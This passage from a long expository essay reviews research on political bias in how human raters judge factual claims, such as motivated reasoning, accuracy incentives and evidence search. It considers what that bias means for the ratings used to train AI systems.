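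These arguments don't apply equally well to factual questions. Rini's works best for questions such as which health policy is better, because what counts as better depends on one's values. Whether homicides fell after a law passed does not depend on anyone's values, so sharing a party with a source is weaker evidence that the source is right. Levy's argument applies more easily to factual questions, since a lobby group can mislead people about homicide figures as well as about policy. It also implies that distrust of the other side should grow as a topic becomes more heated, because the other side's sources then have more to gain from misleading people.

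Critics have found weaknesses in Levy's argument too. Alex Worsnip notes that people can be exploited by their own side as well as by the other. Boyd Millar argues that speakers are less likely to lie to opponents in public, because their supporters hear the lie too and may lose confidence in them. A published study cited in an AI system's answer is a public statement.

Elise Woodard objects that people often take their values from their party, and sharing those values is then no sign that the party is right. She cites a finding that people whose party no longer matched their position on an issue changed the position in 53% of cases and the party in only 28%. The 2024 paper replies that following a party is a sensible shortcut for people who cannot work out a policy's effects themselves. Experiments have also found people moving towards the stated positions of the opposing party's leaders,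 which is hard to explain by loyalty alone.

Even if the philosophers are right, a rater who has good reason to trust a mistaken institute will mark an incorrect answer as correct. Their argument matters for the remedy, because such a rater should respond to better evidence about which sources are accurate.

### Kahan's reply: where prior beliefs come from

Kahan answers that prior beliefs may themselves be products of identity. In an online essay, he uses Bayes' rule to distinguish two errors. In confirmation bias, people give evidence more weight when it fits what they already believe. In politically motivated reasoning, their political outlook determines both what they already believe and how much weight they give the evidence, so the belief appears to determine the weight even though neither causes the other.

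Prior beliefs and group loyalty can be told apart by how a rater's beliefs change. Both raters in the first example gave the study the weight it deserved, whatever they thought of the law. A rater who lets politics set the weight might treat every unwelcome study as worthless, multiplying the odds by 1 each time. That rater would still be at 80% after ten studies against the law, whereas the reasoner in the example fell to 31% after two. Tappin and colleagues therefore measured beliefs before and after people received information, and compared the result with what Bayes' rule required.

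According to Kahan, the two theories also differ over new issues. If prior beliefs are the cause, people should not divide along party lines over a topic on which they have no beliefs yet, whereas if political outlook is the cause, they should divide as soon as they see which side the evidence favours. This is a good test in principle, but few topics are entirely new. Someone who has never heard of a technology may still have firm prior beliefs about the industry that makes it or the agency that regulates it.

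Kahan, like his critics, rejects studies that infer bias when people keep their opinion after reading evidence against it. Those people may have accepted the evidence and become less sure without changing sides, as the rater who moved from 80% to 57% did. They may also have heard the same arguments years ago, in which case hearing them again should not change their opinion.

His reply is consistent with the prior-belief explanation, since it only offers a different account of how raters came to hold the same beliefs. A rater's judgment of a single answer is not enough to show which account is true. Someone who acquired a belief out of loyalty may now hold it sincerely and weigh new evidence about it fairly. A company that wants to improve its ratings may care more about how its raters treat evidence now than about how they formed their beliefs.

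### Raters who do not think the question through

Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have argued that people believe false political claims mainly because they don't think enough about them. In *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres call the general idea the analytic thinking account and distinguish it from the knowledge deficit account, which attributes false beliefs to a lack of basic scientific knowledge. On the first account, a rater may know what a control group is and still not stop to check whether a study had one.

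Limited effort produces a political pattern because people who don't work out an answer rely on what comes to mind. In the bat-and-ball problem that is ten cents, and on a gun law it is what they already think about gun laws. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024), in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, suggest that people who cannot interpret a table of results may fall back on strongly held prior beliefs. Unlike the rater in the worked example, who read the study and gave it its proper weight, a rater who makes no effort gives it hardly any weight.

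Suppose a rater works through 40% of the answers and judges them all correctly, then accepts every remaining answer that is politically congenial and rejects every one that is uncongenial. If half of the answers on each side are correct, the rater accepts 80% of the congenial answers and 20% of the uncongenial ones, a gap of 60 percentage points, and is right 70% of the time. A rater who works through 80% of the answers and treats the rest the same way accepts 60% and 40%, a gap of 20 points, and is right 90% of the time. In this example, the gap always equals the share of answers the rater didn't work through. More effort improves accuracy and reduces political bias, so a company would not have to choose between them.

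Identity protection implies that reasoning skill drives the two sides further apart, whereas Pennycook and colleagues expect people who reason better to hold more scientific views whatever their politics. They also object that researchers drew broad conclusions about politics and science from a handful of prominent issues, chiefly climate change, evolution and vaccination. Kahan expects skill to widen the divide on only a few issues, so part of the dispute is over how many there are.

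Kahan responds in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2* that the best reasoners are the most polarized, and that experiments have shown people using their reasoning ability to defend their group. Lack of effort alone cannot easily explain these results, since the most polarized people are also those most inclined to think.

Glüer-Pagin and Spectre question whether the gun table experiment is an example of motivated reasoning. On Kahan's own explanation, politics affected when numerate people stopped checking the figures, rather than how much weight they gave the evidence. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre conclude that people had a motive to reason, but that the reasoning itself was not motivated. Those who kept checking reasoned correctly, and those who stopped made too little effort. The motive also need not be loyalty. People are more likely to recheck a bill when the total surprises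 them, and a finding that contradicts a firm belief is surprising.

If that is right, effort still matters, but a company needs raters to apply it evenly. Telling them to compare the rates in every table, even when their first impression seems plausible, might help more than hiring people who are better at arithmetic.

### Ratings that the rater does not believe

Some raters may know that an answer is wrong and mark it correct anyway. In 2015, John Bullock, Alan Gerber, Seth Hill and Gregory Huber, and in a separate paper Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna, argued that some people give expressive answers to survey questions, such as whether unemployment rose under a president, to show support for their party. Their main evidence was that small payments for correct answers narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans.

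*How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information on the Beliefs* describes research by Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks in which people compared two unlabelled photographs, one of the crowd at Donald Trump's inauguration and one of the crowd at Barack Obama's. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that the Trump photograph showed more people, although it plainly did not. It is hard to believe that all of them saw it that way. Supporters of the party out of power also rate the economy worse than supporters of the president's party do, but their own economic behaviour does not seem to match their ratings. Some people give false answers because they find them funny or outrageous.

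Paying raters for accuracy can change answers they give to back their side against their own beliefs, because the bonus can outweigh the satisfaction of doing so. Suppose a rater values backing their side as much as 10 cents, and is 90% sure that an answer unfavourable to their side is correct. Marking it correct raises their chance of earning the bonus from 10% to 90%, so they do better by answering honestly once the bonus exceeds 12.5 cents. If they are only 60% sure, the chance rises from 40% to 60%, and the bonus has to exceed 50 cents. A rater who thinks the unfavourable answer is probably wrong gains nothing by marking it correct, however large the bonus.

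Paying raters for correct answers may make them think harder as well as answer more honestly, so a narrower gap between parties could mean that unpaid raters had made little effort. Reading a narrower gap as a sign of honesty also assumes that raters expect the reference answer to be true. A rater who suspects the company of political bias may give the answer they think it wants in order to earn the bonus, which is no more candid than giving the answer that favours their party.

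The fear of losing the work should make paid raters more candid than survey respondents, but raters who know that their ratings will train an AI system may be less candid in the hope of influencing what it tells other people. An insincere rating affects the training in the same way as a sincere one.

### What each explanation predicts

To tell these explanations apart, researchers can pay people for accuracy, give them more evidence, compare people of different skill, or assign them an identity at random. They cannot assign a lifelong party loyalty, but they can put people into new groups or give them a side to argue for. Random assignment gives the groups the same prior beliefs on average, so a gap that opens afterwards cannot come from differences in those beliefs. If no gap opens, the result is harder to interpret, because people may not care enough about a group they joined ten minutes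 ago to protect it.

Paying raters for correct answers is the least decisive of these tests. The gap should narrow if raters are making limited effort or giving expressive answers, but it may also narrow somewhat if they are protecting their identity. In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, Kahan lists whether money can neutralize the bias as an unsettled question. Comparing raters by skill better separates limited effort from identity protection, since the two explanations predict opposite results. It is less useful for testing prior beliefs, because skilled people may respond better to evidence but may also have read more of their own side's arguments and become surer of them.

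The table shows what should happen to the political gap in ratings if each explanation were the only one at work.

| Explanation | Pay for accuracy | Added evidence | Higher skill | Randomly assigned identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity protection | Narrows if the money outweighs the habit; the theory gives no amount | Stays or widens, because raters discount unwelcome evidence | Widens on issues tied to group identity | A gap opens if people care about the new group |
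| Different prior beliefs | Little change, because raters already report what they believe | Narrows if both sides trust the sources; may widen if they don't | No firm prediction | No gap |
| Limited effort | Narrows if raters are able to work out the answer | Narrows if the evidence is easy to follow; otherwise little change | Narrows | No gap |
| Expressive answers | Narrows, most of all where raters privately know the answer | Little change, because raters are not saying what they think | No firm prediction | A gap may open, but pay should narrow it |

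## Does political identity sway ratings when knowledge is equal?

If political bias in ratings came only from different prior beliefs, it should disappear among people who know the same things. Assigning people an identity at random is one way to test this.

### Teams assigned at random

*Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation* (Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski, 2026) reports two experiments of this kind with 1,411 American adults. They were recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, the researchers gave them a sham personality test like those on entertainment websites. The test seemed to assign people to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team based on personality, but the assignment was random.

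Participants then judged whether a series of statements were true or false. Some favoured Spain, such as the claim that it has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece, and others favoured Greece. Because each statement that suited one team went against the other, differences in plausibility between statements could not explain a gap between the teams. Knowledge could not explain it either, since the groups did not differ in what they knew beforehand.

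Participants nevertheless had a lower acceptance threshold for statements that favoured their own team. Hubeny describes the shift as running both ways, with people also less willing to accept statements that didn't suit their team. Explanations based on prior beliefs or limited effort predict no gap here, so the experiments are the most direct evidence that belonging to a side can move the threshold by itself.

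It is less clear that the bias came from the kind of loyalty Kahan describes. His argument rests on the social consequences of disagreeing with friends and colleagues, and doubting Spain's record in the Nobel Prizes has no such consequences. A milder motive, such as the pleasure of thinking well of one's own group, must have been enough. If bias appears without any social pressure, the privacy of paid rating is unlikely to remove it.

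The sham test may also have given participants a clue about the answers. Someone who thinks well of themselves and has just been told that they resemble the Spanish might infer that Spain does well at things people admire. That person would be reasoning from false information, with no wish to protect a group. Other participants may have treated the teams as a game and cheered for their side without believing their answers. However, Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, expect unsure partisans to form sincere beliefs about unfamiliar claims.

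The size of an effect measured this way does not carry over to party politics, where it could be larger or smaller, so estimates have to come from real partisans. A few minutes on Team Greece create a much weaker attachment than a lifetime in a party, which could make the measured effect too small. But most Americans can probably only guess how many Nobel laureates Greece has produced, so even a slight pull could decide their answer. A rater who has followed the gun law debate for years has firmer beliefs that a slight pull might not shift.

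### Real partisans judging headlines

Gawronski, Ng and Luke ran four experiments with 2,423 participants and left out the source of each claim. Earlier studies of fake news had usually shown it. In those studies, the false headlines came from dubious websites and the true ones from mainstream outlets, so participants could do well by judging the outlet and ignoring the claim.

Even without that help, participants could tell true claims from false ones to a considerable extent. They also showed a strong partisan bias, which was unrelated to this ability. The bias predicted who would believe false claims better than the ability did. When Gawronski and colleagues asked people whether they would share a claim online, the partisan bias remained strong but the truth of the claim made little difference. The wording of a rating question therefore matters. A question about accuracy draws on what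 people know, while one closer to "would you pass this on?" may draw mostly on which side they are on.

Partisan bias was larger among participants who were more confident in their judgments. A PsyPost comment on the experiments attributes the gap between the two kinds of claim to overconfidence and a failure to recognise the limits of one's knowledge. PsyPost is a psychology news site. The link with confidence fits the prior-belief explanation as well as it fits loyalty, because people who are surer of their beliefs have more reason to doubt a claim that contradicts them. The participants already had their own politics before the experiments, so the results can't separate the two explanations.

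Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, give a better idea of the size of the bias. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 articles in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated true headlines and headlines that fact-checkers had found false. People rated the true headlines 1.12 standard deviations higher, a large difference. In 31 samples, researchers had also sorted the headlines by the political side they favoured, usually with a pretest.

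Participants told true headlines from false ones about equally well whichever side the headlines favoured. The difference was 0.08 standard deviations and not statistically significant. But they were much more sceptical of headlines that went against their politics. Pfänder and Altay measure scepticism as how far people underrate true headlines minus how far they overrate false ones, and this score was 0.78 standard deviations higher for uncongenial headlines than for congenial ones. That means people rated uncongenial headlines about 0.39 standard deviations lower, whether or not they were true, because a drop of that size adds 0.39 to the error on true headlines and takes 0.39 off the error on false ones.

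*Susceptibility to online misinformation* fitted a single signal detection model to the individual answers from 31 American experiments and reached much the same conclusion.

| Effect of a headline's political side | Pfänder and Altay | *Susceptibility to online misinformation* |
|---|---|---|
| Telling true from false | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.17) | 0.10 (−0.01 to 0.20) |
| Willingness to accept a headline | 0.78 (0.62 to 0.94) | 0.29 (0.22 to 0.37) |

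The figures 0.78 and 0.29 are in different units, so their sizes can't be compared directly. In both analyses, the side a headline favours changes how readily people accept it but has little or no effect on their ability to tell true from false. The American analysis found no credible difference between Democrats and Republicans in how strongly they favoured their own side. The two analyses probably share many experiments, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

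Both analyses also share a weakness that randomly assigned teams avoid. A Republican is more likely to have seen a pro-Republican headline before, and people tend to believe what is familiar. In the six American experiments that asked about familiarity, participants were much more likely to call familiar headlines true, whether or not they were. The researchers acknowledge that familiarity could explain part or even all of the political effect, so neither analysis shows how much of the shift comes from loyalty.

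### Doubting true claims and believing false ones

Raters with a partisan bias can err by believing false claims that suit them or by rejecting true claims that do not. Pfänder and Altay found mostly the second kind of error. People were too sceptical of uncongenial headlines, with a scepticism of 0.58, but about right on congenial ones, where it was −0.20 and not reliably different from zero. Stanford University's *New study shows that partisanship trumps truth* describes a similar result in a single study, in which people were more likely to disbelieve unwelcome true news than to believe welcome false news.

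These figures also fit a simpler explanation, in which participants were slightly sceptical of all headlines (by 0.19, the midpoint between 0.58 and −0.20) and then leaned 0.39 either way according to politics. The general scepticism depends partly on how researchers present and choose the headlines. It was stronger when headlines had a picture and an opening line, as in a Facebook post. It disappeared in three papers whose researchers collected headlines from news sites as they appeared, instead of taking false ones from fact-checkers. Participants in those studies were too ready to believe headlines, and were also worse at telling true from false.

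Whether bias mainly makes raters reject true claims or accept false ones therefore depends on the material. AI answers are usually fluent, and if raters tend to trust them, the same political lean would mostly make raters miss errors in answers that suit their politics.

### Why Republicans scored lower

The American meta-analysis found one large difference between the parties, in the ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Republicans scored 0.42 lower than Democrats, and the overall average was 1.19. Republicans were also slightly more inclined to call any headline true. Taken at face value, these results might lead a company to conclude that Democrats make better raters of factual answers.

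The choice of headlines could produce such a gap between people of equal ability. Suppose every true headline in a test favours Democrats and every false one favours Republicans. A Democrat with the habits of the invented rater from the first section accepts 80% of the true headlines and 20% of the false ones, and so is right 80% of the time. A Republican with the same habits accepts half of each and is right half the time. The two are equally able and equally biased, but on this test bias raises the Democrat's accuracy and lowers the Republican's.

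No real test is so lopsided, and the researchers put party and the headline's political side into the same model, which should remove much of this distortion. It can't remove all of it, because the true and false headlines differ in other ways. The researchers note that most studies take false headlines from fact-checking organisations and true ones from mainstream outlets. A Democrat who reads those outlets may remember the true stories. Showing the source of a headline improved everyone's judgments and helped Republicans more than Democrats, which suggests that part of the gap came from not knowing where a headline came from.

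Some of the gap may be real. The researchers cite evidence that misinformation more often favours conservative positions and that Republicans see and share more articles from unreliable websites. If so, a test with equal numbers of true and false headlines for each side would be fairer but less like the news people see. Either way, the 0.42 figure reflects how Americans did on headlines that researchers chose, and it excludes independents. The mix of true and false claims in AI answers may be quite different, so a company would have to measure the gap on its own material before drawing conclusions about whom to hire.

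### No political gap over COVID-19 figures

Not every contested question produces a political gap. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) gave 1,500 Americans tables like the one in Kahan and colleagues' experiment on gun bans, with the same misleading counts. Everyone read one table about a skin cream and one about COVID-19. The COVID-19 tables covered masks, lockdowns, the side effects of a vaccine, and hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Donald Trump had promoted. For example, the researchers expected Republicans to do better than Democrats when a table showed masks raising the infection rate, and worse when it showed the opposite.

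The researchers collected the data in the last days of October 2020, just before the presidential election, when COVID-19 was a highly partisan topic. Yet Democrats and Republicans read every table about equally well. Across the four political topics, the estimate comparing congenial with uncongenial tables was 0.99 (range 0.93 to 1.05), where 1 means no difference. With 880 partisans in this comparison, the researchers might have missed a gap of up to roughly seven percentage points, but not one as large as the gap over gun bans, which was 25 points or more.

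Participants' existing beliefs had a very large effect. One table compared how often patients with COVID-19 and patients with flu had a dry cough. When it showed that the cough was more common with COVID-19, 84% read it correctly, but when the researchers swapped the columns, 91% got it wrong. Most people had heard that a dry cough was a sign of COVID-19, and read the table accordingly.

Maguire and colleagues conclude that the divide over the pandemic owes more to prior beliefs and a lack of reasoning than to political motives. Their data support only part of this. People of both parties made the same mistake on the cough question, which was not political. But if prior beliefs explained the political divide, the parties, which disagreed sharply about the pandemic in polls, should have made different mistakes about masks and lockdowns. They did not, which counts against the prior-belief explanation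 as well as Kahan's. Perhaps the polls reflected disagreement about how serious the threat was, while most people had similar hunches about what a mask does. The exclusions may also have mattered. The researchers dropped 681 recruits who failed attention checks, some of whom had given inconsistent answers about their party, and careful participants are less likely to rely on politics.

Masks were almost certainly a sign of group membership by October 2020, so a defender of Kahan's view would need another explanation for the missing gap. Maguire and colleagues point to a Swedish experiment with similar tables about immigration and crime, in which people did read the figures to suit their outlook. When Hubeny and colleagues asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 vaccines without a table, bias towards their own side helped to explain which false claims they accepted. The missing gap may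 therefore be due to the task as much as the topic. Working through a table leaves less room for politics than judging whether a bare claim sounds right, although politics still affected how people read the table in the gun-ban experiment.

### Evidence persuades partisans until they feel hostile

Raters who favor claims that suit their politics may still learn from claims that don't. Kim's *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts* reports two experiments with 6,020 people on the Affordable Care Act (Obamacare), the American health insurance law. In 2016, some participants read an article arguing that the law was driving up health care costs, and others read one arguing that it was slowing their growth. Each article offered four pieces of evidence, in either a strong or a weak version. A control group read about something else.

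Members of both parties moved towards the evidence, even when it went against their party. On average, the articles narrowed the gap in support for the law by about four percentage points. Stronger evidence moved people further, but partisan resistance was no greater when the evidence was weak. People also did not remember the evidence selectively. The effects had mostly faded after 80 days, and those of welcome evidence faded at least as fast as those of unwelcome evidence. According to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, people rarely harden their beliefs when someone refutes them.

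Kim's second experiment, in 2018, changed how people felt before they read by randomly assigning 4,506 participants to write either about why their own party dissatisfied them or about why they preferred it and disliked the other one. They then read a polite article about the law or the same article with insults added, such as calling politicians on the other side idiotic. Among people who had criticised their own party and read a polite article, uncongenial evidence shifted support for the law by six points and congenial evidence by four. Among those who had written about disliking the other party, read the insults, or both, uncongenial evidence shifted support by only three points and congenial evidence by seven. This left members of the two parties in the latter group about five points further apart than if they had read nothing about the law.

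Kim randomly assigned who would be made to feel hostile, so different prior beliefs can't explain the change. Republicans who wrote about the Democrats' faults and then read a polite article in favour of the law did not move at all, whereas those in the calm condition moved six points. The effect therefore doesn't depend only on insults, which give readers a fair reason to trust an author less. The calm condition was not neutral, since people had just written about their own party's failings, although the 2016 experiment found similar openness without that task. Kim tested only one law and did not check whether the wider gap lasted.

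Rating work probably resembles the calm condition more than the hostile one, since nobody asks raters to list the other party's faults before they start. But an answer about a politician they loathe, or a run of angry prompts from users, might have the same effect. The experiment also measured changes in people's own opinions, which are not quite the same as ratings, since a person can distrust a study and still learn from it.

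### How large the effect is

For American party politics, the evidence points to a shift in the threshold for judging a claim true. Experiments with randomly assigned teams and the hostile conditions in Kim's study show that identity and partisan feeling can cause a shift even when prior beliefs are equal. The meta-analyses measure a shift among real partisans but don't separate loyalty from familiarity and belief. Most of this evidence concerns short political headlines. The gap between political groups appeared over gun bans and, in Sweden, over immigration, but not over COVID-19 tables, so whether a topic is in the news doesn't reliably predict whether raters will divide over it.

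If Pfänder and Altay's pooled averages described one rater marking answers correct or incorrect, that rater would accept about 75% of correct congenial answers but 61% of correct uncongenial ones, and 32% of incorrect congenial answers but 20% of incorrect uncongenial ones. The rater would be right on about 71% of congenial answers and 70% of uncongenial ones. The partisan bias is 0.39, a little under half that of the invented rater in the first section, and here too, checking percent correct would not reveal it.

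The bias would be easier to see when raters compare two answers. Under the same model, this rater picks the correct answer about 70% of the time when it is uncongenial and the incorrect one is congenial, and about 86% of the time when the correct answer is the congenial one. An unbiased rater of equal ability would pick it about 79% of the time in both cases.

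## Are biased ratings sincere, and do pay, research or clearer evidence reduce them?

The headline experiments record what people marked as true, which may differ from what they believed. If part of the gap between the parties comes from people answering to show party loyalty, rewarding accuracy should remove that part. Researchers first tested this with questions about the American economy, and later with claims that hardly anyone could have seen before.

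### Small payments and familiar facts

American unemployment fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988, Ronald Reagan's last full year as president. In a national survey that year, over 80% of strong Republicans said that unemployment had improved, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) cite this gap in *You Cannot be Serious* and ask how much of it reflects what people actually think.

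Prior and colleagues asked two nationally representative samples, 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008, about the unemployment rate, the federal debt, health insurance and similar topics. A randomly chosen group earned $1 for each correct answer in 2004 and $2 in 2008. Time limits of about a minute kept people from looking up the answers. George W. Bush was president in both years, so guessing too low an unemployment rate was a congenial error for a Republican, and guessing too high a rate was one for a Democrat. They measured bias as the share of congenial errors minus the share of uncongenial ones.

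Among unpaid partisans, 39.6% of answers were errors that favored their own side and 28.1% were errors that went against it, a bias of 11.5 percentage points. Among paid partisans the shares were 34.8% and 28.7%, a bias of 6.1 points. Payment therefore cut the bias by almost half, mainly by turning errors that favored their own side into correct answers. This estimate is imprecise, and the margin of error runs from almost no reduction to about ten points.

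In 2008 a third group received, instead of money, a message that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy was very important to the researchers. Their bias was 3.4 points, compared with 3.8 in the paid group and 9.9 in the group that received neither. Prior and colleagues conclude that many partisans treat a factual question as a request for their opinion unless something indicates otherwise. When the questions mentioned President Bush by name, the money and the message had only about half as much effect, although that difference could be due to chance.

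Both reduced bias only among people who knew a fair amount about politics. Without them, more knowledgeable partisans were more biased, and with them this link disappeared. People with little political knowledge presumably had no better answer to give.

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs*, paid people small amounts for answering "don't know" as well as for correct answers, which sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. They add that Americans know little about politics but often recognise that they don't know. Some partisan answers must therefore have been guesses by people who would have admitted they didn't know if paid to.

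These results don't show that people were lying. A Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate may infer that it is high because a Republican is in office, and a couple of dollars may be enough to make that person think of a better way to guess.

### Paying for accuracy on unfamiliar claims

The government publishes the unemployment rate every month, so people may remember the right figure. An AI system's answer may contain claims the rater has never seen. Stein and colleagues expected pay to help less with such claims, because a bonus cannot draw out knowledge that people don't have.

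Researchers took 20 politically charged academic journal findings that most people were unlikely to know and summarised each in a tweet-length text. They left ten summaries unchanged and rewrote the other ten to contradict the research. Across three studies, 1,344 liberals and conservatives in the United States judged these claims.

The first study used 350 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Their task was to "share" a message if they believed it and "discard" it otherwise. Half received a flat $1.50. The other half received $1.50 plus 10 cents for each correct judgment and minus 10 cents for each incorrect one.

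The bonus reduced the gap between congenial and uncongenial claims by 33.5%, leaving about two-thirds of it. The first four rows of the table give the acceptance rates that Stein and colleagues published. The remaining rows give signal detection measures, which they did not calculate, derived from those rates with the usual formulas for d′ and c.

| | Flat fee | Bonus for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
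| True congenial claims accepted | 68.1% | 65.8% |
| True uncongenial claims accepted | 40.0% | 46.5% |
| False congenial claims accepted | 52.1% | 41.8% |
| False uncongenial claims accepted | 26.2% | 25.2% |
| Truth sensitivity (d′), congenial | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Truth sensitivity (d′), uncongenial | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Acceptance threshold (c), congenial | −0.26 | −0.10 |
| Acceptance threshold (c), uncongenial | 0.45 | 0.38 |
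| Partisan bias | 0.71 | 0.48 |

Without a bonus, participants accepted 52.1% of false claims that suited their politics but 40.0% of true claims that did not. The bonus reversed that order, though the gap was only a few points. It mainly changed judgments of these two kinds of claim, where politics and accuracy conflicted, and barely changed judgments of true claims that suited participants' politics or false claims that did not.

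Truth sensitivity (d′) rose by about 0.2 on both sides, while partisan bias fell by about a third. Stein and colleagues attribute the part of the bias that disappeared to insincere answers. The rise in d′ fits that explanation, because people who stop pretending will look better at telling true from false, but it fits greater effort equally well. These values describe the participants as a group, and pooling people with different thresholds makes both d′ and the bias look smaller than they are for a typical individual.

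Overall accuracy rose from about 57% without pay to 61% with pay. If the same people had to choose between a true claim that went against their politics and a false one that suited them, the standard model predicts that unpaid participants would pick the true claim only 41% of the time, and paid participants 53%. If the true claim suited their politics and the false one did not, both groups would pick the true claim about 78% of the time.

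### Larger bonuses and a safe option

Ten cents may be too little to change what people report. In their second study, Stein and colleagues raised the incentive 15-fold. They asked 402 people recruited from Prolific about the same 20 claims. Some participants gained $1.50 for each correct judgment and lost $1.50 for each incorrect one, while the others received a flat $3.

With this bonus, the gap shrank by only 21.6% (14.4% for true claims and 28.6% for false ones), less than with the 10-cent bonus. Calculated as before, partisan bias was 0.82 without this bonus and 0.64 with it, and accuracy rose by less than three points. Stein and colleagues estimate that the remaining bias cost participants 57% of their bonus on average, or $7.20 each.

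A participant who is 60% sure that a congenial claim is false gains an average of 4 cents by saying so under the small bonus and 60 cents under the large one. If people had been giving up 10 or 20 cents a claim to answer insincerely in favor of their side, the larger bonus should have stopped them. The two studies drew on different websites, so their percentages are not strictly comparable, but it is hard to attribute the remaining 78% of the gap to insincerity that cost people little.

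People may also have had no idea about many claims and let politics decide. Stein and colleagues tested this in their third study, with 592 people from Prolific, by making "false" a safe answer that neither gained nor lost money. Calling a claim true could gain or lose money, and they varied the amounts. The break-even column, calculated from those amounts, shows how sure a person would have to be that a claim is true for calling it true to pay off on average.

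| Payment scheme | Calling a true claim true | Calling a false claim true | Break-even confidence | Fall in bias, true claims | Fall in bias, false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | +$1.50 | −$0.50 | 25% | 27% | 36% |
| Neutral | +$1.50 | −$1.50 | 50% | 37% | 25% |
| Discouraging | +$0.50 | −$1.50 | 75% | 39% | 44% |

If participants had been guessing, those in the discouraging scheme should have called almost everything false, and the gap should have nearly vanished, but more than half of it remained. Stein and colleagues infer that many participants were confident in their mistaken beliefs. That follows only if participants understood the payments. The 75% figure takes some working out, and people who ignored it and chose whichever answer seemed more likely would also have left a large gap.

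By contrast, Bullock and colleagues' payments for "don't know" answers worked well. The results probably differ because people can usually tell whether they have ever heard the unemployment rate. A new claim about immigration or policing resembles things they already believe, so they may not notice that they know nothing about that claim.

### What the sincerity finding depends on

Stein and colleagues caution that the academic findings used as reference answers may be uncertain, out of date or coloured by researchers' own politics. One of the 20 claims, about a decline in undocumented migrants, had been true some years earlier, but the trend had since changed. A wrong reference answer distorts accuracy scores but not their measure of bias, which is the difference between how an average conservative and an average liberal classify the same message. If 60% of conservatives and 30% of liberals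 accept a claim, the gap is 30 points whether the claim is true or false.

The threshold measure is nearly as robust to labelling errors. Because c adds the two z values, swapping all the "true" and "false" labels would leave partisan bias at 0.71, whereas d′ would change sign. Relabelling only a few claims would change the bias slightly. A company that rates answers on contested questions can therefore estimate its raters' partisan bias even where it doubts its own reference answers, provided that it knows the raters' politics.

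Participants may also have given the answers they expected social scientists to give, in which case the true gap in their beliefs is larger than the measured one. Some may have looked up the answers, although Stein and colleagues would then have expected bias to drop much more. The sample was not representative of Americans, and its conservatives were less conservative than those in the population.

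The last limit is that participants could have met claims related to the "new" ones before and carried those beliefs over. Sincere answers therefore don't show whether group loyalty or differing prior beliefs produced them, since people mean what they say in both cases. The word "share" may also have made unpaid participants look more partisan than if they had simply been asked whether the claim was correct, because earlier experiments found that people attend less to truth when deciding what to pass on than when judging accuracy.

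### Searching for evidence before judging

If most biased ratings are sincere, reducing them requires changing what raters believe. In *Searching for or reviewing evidence improves crowdworkers’ misinformation judgments*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2023) had pools of liberal and conservative raters judge whether 374 news-like articles were misleading, using three versions of the task.

With no research, raters viewed the article and gave a judgment. With individual research, they also had to search for corroborating evidence and link to the best they found. With collective research, raters instead reviewed links that people in the individual condition had collected.

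Liberals and conservatives disagreed less with either kind of research than with none. Individual research also brought ratings closest to those of journalists. In that condition, the combined judgment of sixteen or more raters predicted another journalist's rating better than the combined judgment of three journalists did.

Agreement between the parties doesn't prove that raters are accurate, because raters on both sides could follow the same misleading search results. Their closer match with journalists makes that less likely, but accuracy is measured here against the journalists' judgments, so any political lean the journalists share would count as correct.

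It is less clear why searching helps. Raters who must supply a link have to find a page that supports their judgment, and may discover that most pages contradict it. That would counter both lack of effort and mistaken prior beliefs. In the collective condition, raters saw the evidence without searching for it. This also reduced disagreement, so reading evidence must account for some of the benefit.

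WebGPT's raters had something similar to collective research, because each answer came with references. But the model chose those references to support its own claims, whereas the links in the collective condition came from people looking for the best evidence. A rater who sees only the model's references cannot tell whether a search would have found a stronger study on the other side.

### Making the figures easier to read

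Even a good source helps little if the rater misreads it. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) adapted the gun-ban table for British participants, changing the topic to Muslim prayer rooms. The invented data showed whether support for Islamic extremism had risen or fallen in German towns with more generous prayer-room rules and in towns whose rules had not changed. Other participants read the skin-cream version.

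Everyone answered the problem twice, the second time with help. In one experiment, 974 people received a written explanation of how to add up the towns and work out the percentages, which also stated the results. In the other, 1,004 people saw the percentages next to the counts in the table.

Gustafsson and colleagues measured ideology with a questionnaire on right-wing authoritarianism, which covers support for strict authority and traditional values, and compared people who scored well above average with people who scored well below it. High scorers should welcome a finding that extremism rose with more generous rules, and low scorers a finding that it fell. The table gives the share who read the prayer-room data correctly. They did not report the rates for the attempt after written instructions, but these can be calculated from the averages over both attempts.

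| Reader and finding | Before instructions | After instructions | Before percentages | After percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scorers, extremism fell (congenial) | 71% | 75% | 66% | 87% |
| Low scorers, extremism rose (uncongenial) | 52% | 61% | 47% | 74% |
| High scorers, extremism rose (congenial) | 54% | 56% | 64% | 64% |
| High scorers, extremism fell (uncongenial) | 31% | 47% | 31% | 62% |
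| Average gap in points | 21 | 11 | 26 | 8 |

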